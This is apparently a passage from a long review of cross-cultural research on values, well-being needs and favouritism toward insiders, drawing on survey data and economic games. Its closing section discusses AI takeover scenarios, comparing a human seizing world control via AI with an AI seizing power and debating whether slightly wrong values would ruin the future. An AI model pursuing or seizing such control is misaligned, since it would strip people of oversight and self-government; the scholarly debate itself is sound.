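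The share also depends heavily on the topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated it for 243 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. It averaged 31% for questions about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 13% for the economy and 9% for science and technology. For the qualities people want in children, it was below 10%. Fischer and Schwartz likewise found that conformity, unlike the other values they studied, showed signs of being shared within countries and differing between them.

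Sexuality and religion are also the subjects where people are likely to want rules for everyone. A small average share could therefore make the differences between countries seem less important than they are.

### Cultural distance

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, turned the between-country share of variation into a measure of how far apart any two countries are. They borrowed a statistic that biologists use to compare the genes of two populations. They treated each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant of it, then averaged the shares across all the questions. The distance is 0 when two countries have the same mix of answers to every question, and 1 when everyone within each country gives the same answers and the two countries differ on every question.

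One study measured the distance between countries using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. The distance is the share of the variation in two countries' answers that lies between the countries rather than within them. The distance from the United States was 0.03 for Canada, 0.12 for Japan, 0.15 for China and 0.23 for Egypt, the most distant country. These distances may be slightly too small, because the researchers combined answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" to avoid mistaking a habit of giving strong answers for a strong opinion.

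The average distance between regions was 0.01 within the United States and 0.11 within India. The Indian average is about the same as the distance between Japan and the United States.

### Why a small share does not mean agreement

The psychologists Paul Hanel, Gregory Maio and Antony Manstead argue that researchers exaggerate the differences between groups by reporting only averages. They instead measured how much the groups' answers overlapped. In data from 86,272 people, pairs of groups, such as people with more and less education, shared more than 90% of their answers on average. In a later experiment, people had a more accurate impression of the groups when the research report they read presented similarities as well as differences.

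This is a useful correction to stereotypes, but two groups can overlap completely without their members agreeing, as when half of each group supports abortion and half opposes it. The table shows how often two people chosen at random would give different answers to a yes-or-no question. The middle column is the average for the two countries. The third row uses the figures on obedience, and the figures in the other rows are invented.

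| Share who say yes in each country | Two people from the same country differ | Two people from different countries differ | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 18% and 49% | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows have the same between-country share, but people agree only in the first. We therefore can't infer the size of the value core from that share unless we also know how much people within each country disagree.

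Palikot and colleagues found that countries differ very little in how important people consider family, and almost everyone in every country calls it important. Countries also differ fairly little on economic questions, but within most countries people disagree about whether incomes should be more equal. Family therefore plausibly belongs in the core of shared values, at least in the abstract, while equal incomes do not.

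Jackson and Medvedev's results fit this reading. Countries whose citizens disagreed more with one another tended to be closer to the global average than countries with more internal agreement, such as Norway and Ghana. India and South Africa resemble the rest of the world partly because their citizens hold so many different opinions.

As in the survey about marrying without love, careless or uncertain answers make the between-country share look too small. If the measured share were 12% and half of the remaining 88% were noise, the true share would be 12 out of 56, or 21%. Real differences between people in the same country would still account for most of the variation.

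People in the same country also differ in what they take a value to mean. Hanel asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for examples of how someone might act on particular values. Some differences between the countries were meaningful, but the examples varied more within each country than between countries.

Nationality is a poor guide to whether two people want the same things. A Pakistani who leaves obedience off a list of desirable qualities for children agrees on that point with 82% of Australians but only 51% of Pakistanis.

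## Surveys of psychological needs and well-being

What people value can differ from what benefits them. Sailors needed vitamin C before anyone had heard of it, and someone who sees no point in friends may be miserable without them. People who disagree about what to value, such as a Pakistani who wants obedient children and an Australian who wants independent ones, may therefore still need many of the same things for their own lives to go well.

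Researchers mostly measure well-being by asking people about their own lives. Some questions ask for a *life evaluation*, an overall judgment of one's life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Others ask about recent feelings, such as enjoyment, worry or sadness. The answers can differ. For example, the parent of a newborn may be exhausted and anxious but very satisfied with life.

### Three needs that may work like vitamins

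The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed *self-determination theory*, which holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs:

- **Autonomy** is acting willingly and feeling that one's actions are one's own.
- **Competence** is feeling capable and effective.
- **Relatedness** is feeling close to other people.

Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) report that Deci and Ryan formally identified these needs in 2000 and argued that meeting them matters across cultures, ages and personalities. According to *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, the theory calls something a need only if meeting it directly makes people feel better and frustrating it directly makes them feel worse. Meeting it for a long time must also improve their mental health and how they cope with life. A need can meet these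 conditions even for people who don't think it is important.

If psychological needs are universal, people who care little about autonomy should benefit from it as much as people who care a lot. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction twice in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*. In their first study, of 685 teenagers in Belgium and China, those with more autonomy and competence reported greater well-being, however much they valued them. Relatedness did not predict well-being when the researchers controlled for the other two needs.

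The second study gave the theory more support. *Psychometric properties of the Arabic version of the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction-Frustration* describes the study's participants as 1,051 people in China, Belgium, the United States and Peru, with an average age of 20. This time, satisfaction of each of the three needs helped to predict life satisfaction and vitality, and frustration of each helped to predict symptoms of depression. The links were equally strong in all four countries, and no stronger among people who had a greater desire to have the need met.

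These results support the theory's boldest claim, but the test was probably easy to pass. Few 20-year-olds would say that they don't want to feel capable or loved, so Chen and colleagues may mostly have compared people who wanted these things with people who wanted them very much. Among older people, *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being* found that the links with well-being were similar in China and France for autonomy and relatedness, but not for competence.

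### Whether autonomy is a Western ideal

Critics object that autonomy is an American ideal which psychologists have mistaken for a human need. In one experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) gave word puzzles to children in San Francisco. White American children were most motivated when they chose the puzzles themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mothers had chosen for them.

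Defenders of the theory reply that people can be autonomous without being independent. *Polish Adaptation of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* describes autonomy as a sense of volition and authorship, and its opposite as a feeling of pressure, control and conflict. A girl who trusts her mother's choice may solve the puzzle as willingly as one who chose it herself. In 2003 Valery Chirkov and colleagues asked students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why people like them followed various customs, some of which put the group before the individual. In all four countries, students who followed customs because they agreed with them reported greater well-being than those who felt pressured.

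The reply largely answers the objection, but it also makes the need for autonomy much less specific. A son can be autonomous whether he gladly obeys his father or gladly defies him, so people who agree that autonomy is a need can still disagree about whether parents should choose their children's spouses. People may also follow a custom willingly because nobody ever let them consider another. A questionnaire about willingness would count them as autonomous, although many people would say they had never been free.

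### Needs in 123 countries

Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) looked for shared needs in a much more varied sample, 60,865 people in 123 countries who took part in the Gallup World Poll. They considered six needs: food and shelter, safety, love and support, respect, mastery (close to competence) and autonomy. Their autonomy questions measured something closer to independence than to autonomy as Deci and Ryan define it. For example, Gallup asked whether people had been able to choose how they spent their time the day before.

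Life evaluation was most strongly linked to having enough food and shelter, and positive feelings to love, support and respect. People had more negative feelings mainly when they lacked food and shelter, respect or autonomy. The pattern was fairly consistent across the world's regions, and it persisted after Tay and Diener allowed for household income. In *Wealth and happiness across the world* (2010), Diener and colleagues found that income was a moderately strong predictor of life evaluation but a much weaker predictor of feelings.

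The American psychologist Abraham Maslow argued that people mostly turn to love and esteem after they are fed and safe. Diener told the University of Illinois that Maslow was largely right about which needs matter, but that people can have good relationships even when they lack food or safety. Meeting one need also benefited people about as much whether or not they had met the others. So friendship appears to be good for hungry people too, and not only for people in rich countries.

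These correlations are evidence that the same things accompany well-being almost everywhere, but they don't prove that meeting the needs causes it. Cheerful people may find it easier to make friends. Gallup also asked about love, respect and enjoyment during the same day, so someone in a good mood might answer every question positively. That bias could produce the same correlation in every country without any shared need. The bias is a much less plausible explanation for why people without enough to eat think badly of their lives.

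### High satisfaction with little money

People who grow, catch or build what they need can have food and shelter with little money. In *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents who lived directly off nature. Most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Life satisfaction nevertheless averaged 6.8 out of 10, and was above 8 at four sites. In Gallup's data, only countries with an income per person above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

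Some of this gap comes from differences in the questions. Gallup asks people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, while Galbraith and colleagues asked how satisfied people were. When other surveys asked the satisfaction question in the same countries as Gallup, their latest scores averaged a full point higher. That difference is too small to explain the sites that scored above 8. The satisfaction question may be the better one. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* compared the two in a survey of more than 200,000 people and found satisfaction more closely related to other aspects of well-being.

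People in wealthier households still tended to be more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals. When Galbraith and colleagues added each person's village to the analysis, the share explained rose to 35%. Villages may differ in health, trust or family life, or just in how people use a scale from 0 to 10.

The 19 sites are not a representative sample of small-scale societies, because the researchers chose them for a project on climate change. Average life satisfaction also varied between the sites, and the lowest average was 5.1. *Happy just because* found that people in three Indigenous societies were only slightly more satisfied than neutral. Their reasons varied between societies, but health was common to all three and so, to a lesser extent, was social life. By contrast, *Happy without money* studied communities in two countries and found the highest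 satisfaction where people used money least.

This research makes it hard to argue that people need a modern income to be satisfied, but it does not show that someone used to a modern income would be satisfied without it.

### Where wealth and meaning diverge

The Global Flourishing Study covers more aspects of a good life than satisfaction alone. For its first wave, mostly in 2023, researchers surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries, with samples designed to represent each country's population. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combines answers to twelve questions into an index. Ten of the questions concern happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships, and two concern worry about money and necessities. The table gives average scores out of 10 for six countries. The middle column is an approximation calculated from the other two, and a higher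 score there means less worry.

| Country | Ten questions without money | Two questions on worry | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 | 6.3 | 8.10 |
| Mexico | 8.19 | 4.9 | 7.64 |
| Nigeria | 7.82 | 5.1 | 7.37 |
| United States | 7.18 | 6.8 | 7.11 |
| Sweden | 7.04 | 7.4 | 7.10 |
| Japan | 5.93 | 5.7 | 5.89 |

Mexicans worried far more than Swedes about paying their bills, but they scored more than a point higher on every other measure. People in the richer of the 22 countries tended to report less meaning in their lives, and many rich countries also scored lower on the quality of relationships.

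VanderWeele and colleagues think the decline of religion in rich countries may be a large part of the explanation, and they don't claim that wealth destroys meaning. In every country, people who attended religious services at least weekly scored higher than those who never did, but the difference ranged from 2.33 points in Hong Kong to a negligible 0.15 in India. Religion may help people much more in some places than in others. The few people who attend services in Hong Kong may also differ from their neighbours in other ways.

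Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but lower in India and Tanzania. Unemployed people scored 1.5 points lower than employees in the United States, but barely lower in Kenya. One of the most consistent results was that adults abused as children were doing worse. That finding relied on adults' memories of childhood, and the researchers could not rule out every hidden cause.

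The researchers warn against treating the scores as a ranking of countries, because translations differ and people use rating scales differently. A habit of choosing middling numbers probably doesn't fully explain Japan's low scores, since Japanese people also gave less positive answers to yes-or-no questions. The index gives every question equal weight, including one about whether people can give up happiness now for greater happiness later. Someone who cares mostly about family or God might weight the questions very differently.

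*Cohort update* describes the second and third waves of the study, in which researchers surveyed the same people again. They can use the repeated answers to check whether someone's well-being changed before or after a marriage or a new job. This is better evidence of a cause than a single survey, although a third factor, such as an illness, could still affect both the person's well-being and the life event.

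### How happy people want to be

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 13,000 people in 49 countries on how satisfied with life an ideal or perfect person would be. 97% thought such a person would be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the maximum. Most research on well-being, by contrast, assumes that more happiness is better.

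In Germany and Iceland, around 85% of participants thought the ideal was to be at least "very happy". In Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan, at least 70% chose a lower level. As with ideal affect, people's aims did not depend only on how they already felt. Latin Americans were about as happy as people in north-western Europe, but their ideal was lower.

The question was about a perfect person, and some participants may have wanted more happiness for themselves but thought that a perfect person would never be satisfied. But about a quarter said they did not want to be happier, although they were below the top of the scale. Science in Poland's *Not everyone wants to be happy, study finds* reports that people in many societies associate great happiness with selfishness, carelessness or tempting fate.

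Krys and his colleagues suggest that north-western Europeans were able to aim for maximum happiness because the Gulf Stream gave them mild winters and their region had relatively few diseases. Ideal levels of happiness were higher in countries with safer environments. But north-western European countries also share much of their history, religion and culture, so it is very hard to isolate the effect of climate, a difficulty known as Galton's problem.

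Krys and colleagues suggest that people might want meaning, spirituality and harmony instead of maximum happiness. Japanese culture emphasizes harmony between people, and several African traditions value harmony with both the community and the physical world. They base this suggestion mostly on studies of philosophy and religion, and acknowledge that few large surveys have measured these alternatives. Schwartz's ranking of values offers some indirect support, since it places pleasure well below concern for other people.

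In *Family First* (2023), Krys, Yeung and colleagues compared the level of happiness participants considered ideal for a person with the level they considered ideal for that person's family. On average, participants set a higher ideal for the family in 48 of the 49 countries, while in Ghana there was almost no difference. Surprisingly, the preference was not reliably stronger in collectivist countries, though it was somewhat stronger where people find it harder to leave old relationships and form new ones.

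The preference was widespread but small. On a scale from 1 to 9, average ratings of ideal life satisfaction were 6.94 for the family and 6.71 for the individual. Ratings differed much more than that from person to person. About 83% of the sample were students. Participants also did not have to choose between their own happiness and their family's. A daughter who sincerely wants her parents to be happier than she is might still refuse to give up a career to look after them.

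### A minimum or a full account

Autonomy, competence and relatedness are a plausible minimum for a good life. A future in which people felt coerced, incapable and lonely would probably be bad for nearly everyone, including people who wouldn't list autonomy among their values. Food, shelter and safety belong in the minimum too. Requiring all of these goods would rule out many terrible futures, even if researchers are still unsure how much each one contributes to a good life.

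Surveys of psychological needs and well-being don't fully describe what people want. Many parents would accept a less happy life for the sake of their children, and a believer may think that obeying God matters more than feeling fulfilled. Such people may know what makes them happy and still care more about something else.

People can also meet the same needs in ways that would not work for one another. A monk who willingly follows his order's rule, sings well and loves his brothers has autonomy, competence and relatedness. So does a footballer who loves the game, plays it well and is close to her teammates. If someone forced them to swap lives, both might eventually learn new skills and make new friends, but they would lose their autonomy at once and regain it only if they came to value their new lives.

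## Experiments and surveys on whose interests count

People can agree that everyone needs things such as food, safety and friends, and still disagree about whose needs should count. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught in the fifth century BCE that people should care about other families and other states as much as their own. Mencius, a follower of Confucius who lived about a century later, replied that caring for everyone equally amounts to having no father. Both men thought that people need food, peace and the care of their families, but they disagreed about whether a stranger's father has as strong a claim on us as our own.

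Surveys of values can miss this disagreement, because someone can rank Schwartz's value of benevolence first and still care very little about people they never deal with. To measure how far people's concern extends, researchers usually ask them to divide money or points between people close to them and people who are not.

### Favouring a group that means nothing

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published experiments on British schoolboys aged 14 and 15. In one, they split the boys into two groups at random, but told them the groups were based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided points, worth small amounts of money, between two others. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and could give nothing to himself. The boys mostly favoured their own group. Many accepted fewer points for their own group if that increased its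 lead over the other.

Researchers call such arbitrary groups *minimal groups*. *Group conquers efficacy* cites a review that found the same bias towards one's own group across many kinds of measure. Most of the evidence on children comes from the West, but *The sense of belonging reduces ingroup favoritism in children* reports the bias in a collectivist culture, in a test where sharing meant giving up something of their own. The preschoolers in *The influence of cooperation and competition on preschoolers' prosociality*, however, shared equally with both groups, although they understood who belonged to each. The bias is therefore common, but it does not appear in every child or every test.

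Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 experiments on how people treat insiders and outsiders for *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014). They measured favouritism with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average treatment of insiders and outsiders divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's choices vary). Overall, *d* was 0.32, which means a randomly chosen insider would be treated better than a randomly chosen outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% without favouritism.

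Favouritism was weaker in games such as the *dictator game*, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say (*d* = 0.19). It was stronger in *social dilemmas*, in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate (*d* = 0.42). It was also stronger when both players knew which group the other belonged to. The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi had proposed that people favour their own group because they expect its members to treat them well and want to keep a good reputation within it.

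People can expect more from insiders without thinking that insiders' interests matter more, so the dictator game is the better test of whose interests people count. In that game, people favor insiders slightly. But many of these experiments used groups that the researchers had just invented, and people presumably feel more strongly about their families.

### Compatriots and foreigners in 42 countries

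Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested 18,411 people for favouritism towards a real group, their compatriots. Participants played a two-person *prisoner's dilemma*. They received ten units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at their country's average wage, and decided how many to give to a partner, who had the same choice. Each unit they gave doubled in value. Everyone made 12 decisions: four about compatriots, four about people from other named countries, and four about partners of unknown nationality.

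Most participants played for imaginary money. In Brazil, India and Poland, the researchers paid some participants real money and found no difference between the two groups in how much they favoured compatriots.

People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average effect size (*d*) was 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. Favouritism varied much more within countries (standard deviation 1.25) than between them (0.13), which means that only about 1% of the variance lay between countries.

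Overall generosity varied more. Across all their decisions, Americans gave away 48% of their units and Japanese participants 34%. Since favouritism was modest in both countries, the average American gave more to a foreigner than the average Japanese person gave to a compatriot. People in two countries can therefore be equally biased towards their own nation but differ greatly in how much they give to outsiders.

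All the participants belonged to online survey panels. Romano and colleagues note that earlier research in less industrialized societies found that favouritism varied more between societies, though that research used different games.

### Helping insiders or harming outsiders

The partners of unknown nationality made it possible to tell favouritism from hostility, because participants who were hostile to foreigners should have given them less than they gave unidentified strangers. Romano and colleagues found that the bias came from favouring compatriots instead, and Balliet and his colleagues had reached the same conclusion about groups in general. But the prisoner's dilemma limited how much hostility participants could show, since the worst they could do to a foreigner was give nothing.

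Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) let Israeli students put money into a pool that helped their own group, or into one that helped it just as much but also took money from a rival group. The students overwhelmingly chose the harmless pool. They contributed much more to the harmful pool when it was the only way to help their own group.

This suggests that most people wish outsiders no harm but will let them lose if their own group gains. Such people are a threat to outsiders mainly when land, water or jobs are scarce. Experiments with students and small sums can't show how people behave after years of war, when many do want the other side to suffer.

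### Games in small-scale societies

Starting in the late 1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a large team ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. They mostly used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum, often worth a day's wages or more, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

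A purely selfish player would accept any amount, and a player who expected that would offer almost nothing. No society behaved like this, but offers varied far more than among university students, who usually offer 40–50%. The Machiguenga of Peru offered an average of 26% and almost never rejected a low offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who divide each catch by elaborate rules, offered more than half. Some of the Au and Gnau of New Guinea rejected even offers above half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates a heavy obligation.

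Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where they depended more on cooperating with people outside their families. In a second round, published in 2010, the team measured involvement in markets by how much of their food people bought. They also added the dictator game, in which fear of rejection can't explain generosity. Average dictator offers ranged from about a quarter among the Hadza and the Tsimane' to nearly half in rural Missouri. Offers were again higher in communities that bought more of their food, and in some of the games followers of Christianity or Islam also offered more. Henrich and his colleagues concluded that markets and world religions had helped spread norms of fairness towards strangers.

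The recipients were anonymous members of the player's own community, so the games may be a poor guide to how people would treat a foreigner.

Players may also have brought local customs into the game. When the American anthropologist Jean Ensminger had Orma people in Kenya play a game about contributing to a common pot, they recognized it as *harambee*, a Kenyan practice of raising money for schools and other shared projects, and gave generously. The Hadza gave little in anonymous games but share meat widely in their camps. Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking (2008) found that Tsimane' who were generous in games were not reliably more generous in daily life.

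Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) ran similar games in 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India, and found large differences between villages. They argued that some of the variation Henrich had attributed to culture might come from local conditions, such as a village's size. Henrich and several colleagues disputed this. The link with markets is a correlation across a few societies, so it could also have arisen because people who already dealt fairly with strangers found it easier to trade.

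Later experiments tested the role of religion more directly. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) gave 591 people in eight communities 30 coins and two cups. One cup was for a distant stranger of the same religion, and the other was for the player or a local believer. For each coin, players silently chose a cup and then rolled a die to determine whether the coin should go in that cup or the other one. Because the choice was silent, nobody could catch a player cheating, but honest play would put about 15 coins in each cup. People who thought their god knew about and punished wrongdoing put more coins in the distant stranger's cup.

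In 2019 Martin Lang and colleagues reported a similar result from 15 societies, but the effect of belief in such a god varied from place to place when the recipient belonged to another religion. Religion may therefore widen concern to people whom believers will never meet, but still exclude some neighbors of other religions.

### Dividing $1,000

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries, with samples designed to represent each population. Interviewers asked people to imagine dividing the local equivalent of $1,000 between a stranger from their country and an equally well-off relative, friend, neighbour, or person of the same religion or ethnic group. In a final question, people imagined dividing the money between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

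The researchers interpret the answers with a simple model. A person gives weight *a* to the closer recipient's interests and weight *b* to the stranger's, and an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. Under one standard assumption about how quickly the dollar's value falls, the best share for the closer recipient is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so someone who weighs the two equally gives each half. Closer recipients got 63% on average, which implies that their interests counted about 1.7 times as much as the stranger's (63 ÷ 37).

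The more distant person's average share ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. In the model, these shares correspond to weighting the closer person's interests nearly three times as heavily as the more distant person's in the first three countries, and about 1.2 times as heavily in Ethiopia. But only 8.4% of the variation between individuals came from differences between countries. Careless answers make that figure too low, as in other surveys, but people in the same country clearly disagree a great deal. Around 27% of participants split the money evenly, while 6% gave the closer person everything every time.

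Countries were much more alike in whom people favoured most. Family came first in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. Like the ethnocentrism on Brown's list, though, this shared priority does not unite people, because each person puts their own family first.

Most people also seem to think such favouritism is right. The interviewers asked half of the participants what they would do and the other half what would be morally right. The closer person's share was only 0.6 percentage points lower in the second group. Telling people to assume that both recipients were equally good made no significant difference either. So people who favour their own are mostly not failing to live up to an ideal of impartiality. Many would call this favouritism loyalty, one of Haidt's moral foundations.

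Because both recipients were equally well off, the survey can't show whether people would choose a hungry foreigner over a comfortable cousin. It also measures how people divide money rather than how much they would give, so someone who cared about no one could split the $1,000 evenly and count as fully universalist. Still, people who split the money evenly were about six percentage points more likely to say they had recently helped a stranger than those who gave none of it to the stranger.

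### What people mean by "everyone"

Universalism, or concern for everyone and for nature, ranks near the top in Schwartz's survey. But people who rate "equality" or "social justice" highly may be thinking only of their own society or group.

Schwartz (2007), in *Universalism values and the inclusiveness of our moral universe*, looked for this difference in how people's ratings cluster. For each of 66 societies, he made the same kind of map that researchers use to test his circle of values. In some societies, values about the welfare of outsiders formed their own region, while in others several of them were mixed in with values that people usually apply to their own group, such as honesty towards those they know. Schwartz counted how many of the values about outsiders stayed separate in each society, and treated a higher number as a sign that people there apply morality more widely.

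Democracy and an egalitarian culture were among the predictors of Schwartz's measure of inclusiveness. He then used national samples from 21 countries to examine how universalism related to views on immigration and to activities that benefit the wider society. The results suggested that people in countries with high inclusiveness took universalism to cover all members of society. The high rank of universalism is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, since people in two countries can give it the same rating with different groups in mind. However, the measure is indirect, because Schwartz inferred whom people had in mind from patterns in their ratings.

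### Animals, plants and villains

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) asked about moral concern more directly in *Moral expansiveness around the world*. They showed 6,665 people, recruited through 41 universities, a set of nested circles and a list of 30 beings and things, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, more and less sentient animals, plants and natural environments. Participants placed each one in the inner circle of their moral concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside it altogether (0), so total scores could range from 0 to 90.

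The average score was 46, and only about 4% of the variation lay between countries. The participants' average age was 22, and students around the world may be more alike than their parents are. Placing a pig in a circle also requires no sacrifice, so the scores may reflect what people would like to care about.

A total score can't show who or what a person cares about. Someone who cares about forests and chickens but not about foreigners could get the same score as someone with the opposite priorities. Kirkland and colleagues cite research in which some people valued nature above human outsiders and others did the reverse.

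India shows why these kinds of concern need separate measures. Indians were among the least willing to share money with strangers in the 60-country survey, yet Pew found in 2021 that 39% of Indian adults call themselves vegetarian. Some avoid meat for reasons of purity or caste, but Jains and many Hindus also have a long tradition of avoiding harm to animals. Someone from a country where people treat strangers more equally might still give no thought to chickens on factory farms.

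### Whether security and wealth widen concern

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that human concern has gradually spread from the family and tribe to the nation and then to all of humanity, partly through reasoning. A related idea, close to Inglehart's account of changing values, is that people are freer to care about strangers once they are safe and well fed. If so, differences in how far concern extends might shrink as the world gets richer.

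Historical evidence gives the idea some support. Kirkland and colleagues cite estimates that the rate of violent death in Europe fell ten- to fiftyfold between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century. But police and courts can prevent killings without making anyone care more about strangers. Henrich's results on markets also fit the idea, although trading with strangers may matter more than being rich.

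There is better evidence that danger makes people favour their own group. Michal Bauer and colleagues (2014) ran sharing games with children in Georgia soon after its 2008 war with Russia, and with adults in Sierra Leone after its civil war. Those most affected by war while growing up shared more equally with their own group, but not with outsiders.

Comparisons between countries mostly count against the idea. Cappelen and colleagues found that people in richer countries gave slightly less to the more distant person, with a correlation of −0.24. When the choice was between a compatriot and a foreigner, the correlation with national income was practically zero. Within countries, richer people also tended to divide the money a little less evenly. Romano and colleagues found no link between national favouritism and the rule of law, effective government or the historical burden of disease. Kirkland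 and colleagues found no link between moral expansiveness and income, prosperity, democracy or murder rates.

In Western countries, graduates and people in big cities divided the money more evenly than other people did, but in low- and middle-income countries they divided it less evenly. Only the Western result fits the belief, held by many people in rich countries, that education and city life broaden people's sympathies.

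Trust and family structure seem to matter more than wealth. In the 60-country survey, people gave more to strangers in countries where they trusted outsiders nearly as much as insiders, and less where marriage between cousins was common. Kirkland and colleagues found that, within countries, people who trusted others more had wider moral circles, but the effect was small: a typical difference in trust went with a difference of less than one point on the 90-point scale. None of these results shows which came first, and people may trust strangers because they already care about them.

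Cappelen and colleagues came closer to showing a causal effect for democracy. They compared age groups within each country, since in Spain, for example, only older people have lived under a dictatorship. They also compared immigrants in the same country who had come from more and less democratic countries. In both comparisons, people with more experience of democracy gave more to the distant person. However, the results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers used the original answers, without correcting those that participants or interviewers seemed to have reversed.

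Wealth could still help strangers without changing how people rank them. A parent whose income doubles may give twice as much to foreign charities and spend twice as much on their own children. Both groups would be better off, but the parent would favor their children over foreigners as much as before.

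## Whether a shared core would carry over into one ruler's choices

A ruler who owned everything would be in much the same position as that parent, but would have far more to give, and nobody could object. No such ruler has ever existed, but some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could let one person or a small group take control of the world. They disagree about what would happen next, partly because they disagree about how similar people's values are.

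### Why a ruler might want what most people want

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), compares a human ruler with an AI that seizes power. He says most people like happiness, games, love, pleasure and friendship, so the values of a person chosen at random may be fairly predictable. An AI's values are much harder to predict and might be very strange, which would be a reason to prefer the human.

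Davidson nevertheless leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and the ruler would not be a random person. He expects someone who seizes the world to be unusually self-obsessed, and possibly vengeful or sadistic. But he adds that bad people often behave badly because they gain something by it, so a ruler who already had everything might behave better.

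People who like the same things can still differ greatly in how moral they are. A tyrant may love games, good food and old friends as much as anyone, yet not care whether other people have any.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an American writer on AI, argued in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* that human minds must be alike because of how evolution works. Complex organs depend on many genes working together. Suppose an organ needs six genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one. Only one person in a million (0.1 to the sixth power) would have all six, so natural selection could hardly favour any of them. Complex organs therefore have to evolve gene by gene, with each new gene building on ones that nearly everyone already has. By the time the organ is finished, the whole species has it. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains share nearly all of their design, apart from some possible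 differences between the sexes.

This is a good reason to expect people to share capacities, but a much weaker reason to expect them to share priorities. Small genetic differences or a different upbringing can make the same capacity stronger or weaker. Nearly everyone can feel pity, but some people feel it for a stray dog and others barely feel it for a neighbour. Yudkowsky also thought that people everywhere use identical facial expressions, but the later experiments in Namibia and the Trobriand Islands make that doubtful.

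In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky argues from the similarity of human minds to the similarity of human values. He compares a person's morality to a long calculation whose result they have not worked out. Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, may be mistaken about what a fetus is aware of. He may also be influenced by a Christian upbringing that he no longer considers a good reason to believe anything. Sally, who thinks abortion is right, may be mistaken too. Each expects that most people would agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments. Yudkowsky advises people to treat such disputes as disagreements about a single question, and says it would be extreme to conclude that another person simply has different goals.

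One of his readers gave an example that is hard to fit into this picture. The reader avoided steak because cows might feel pain and fear death, and asked whether any facts about cattle brains could change meat-eaters' minds. Someone replied that they accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. If no further argument would change that answer, the two readers differ in which beings they care about, and neither has made a mistake that the other could correct.

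### Values that agree only in ordinary life

Yudkowsky has also argued that the future would be almost worthless if an AI with slightly wrong values controlled it. An AI with no concept of boredom, for example, might replay one perfect experience for ever. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the same argument would not apply to a human ruler.

The argument is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people try to maximize it. Two people may agree about nearly all the choices they face in ordinary life. But a ruler with immense power could choose from a much wider range of possible futures, and the one that best suited the ruler's values might rank far from the top for everyone else.

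Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split. A utilitarian and a religious believer both think people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, Alexander suggests, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even very similar people could diverge this way. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often belong to the same communities and think in the same style, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want endless bliss and negative utilitarians want nothing to exist.

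People might converge on the same values if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Humans share bodies, genes and ways of learning that an AI would lack, but he says no one has yet shown that these similarities are enough to make people converge.

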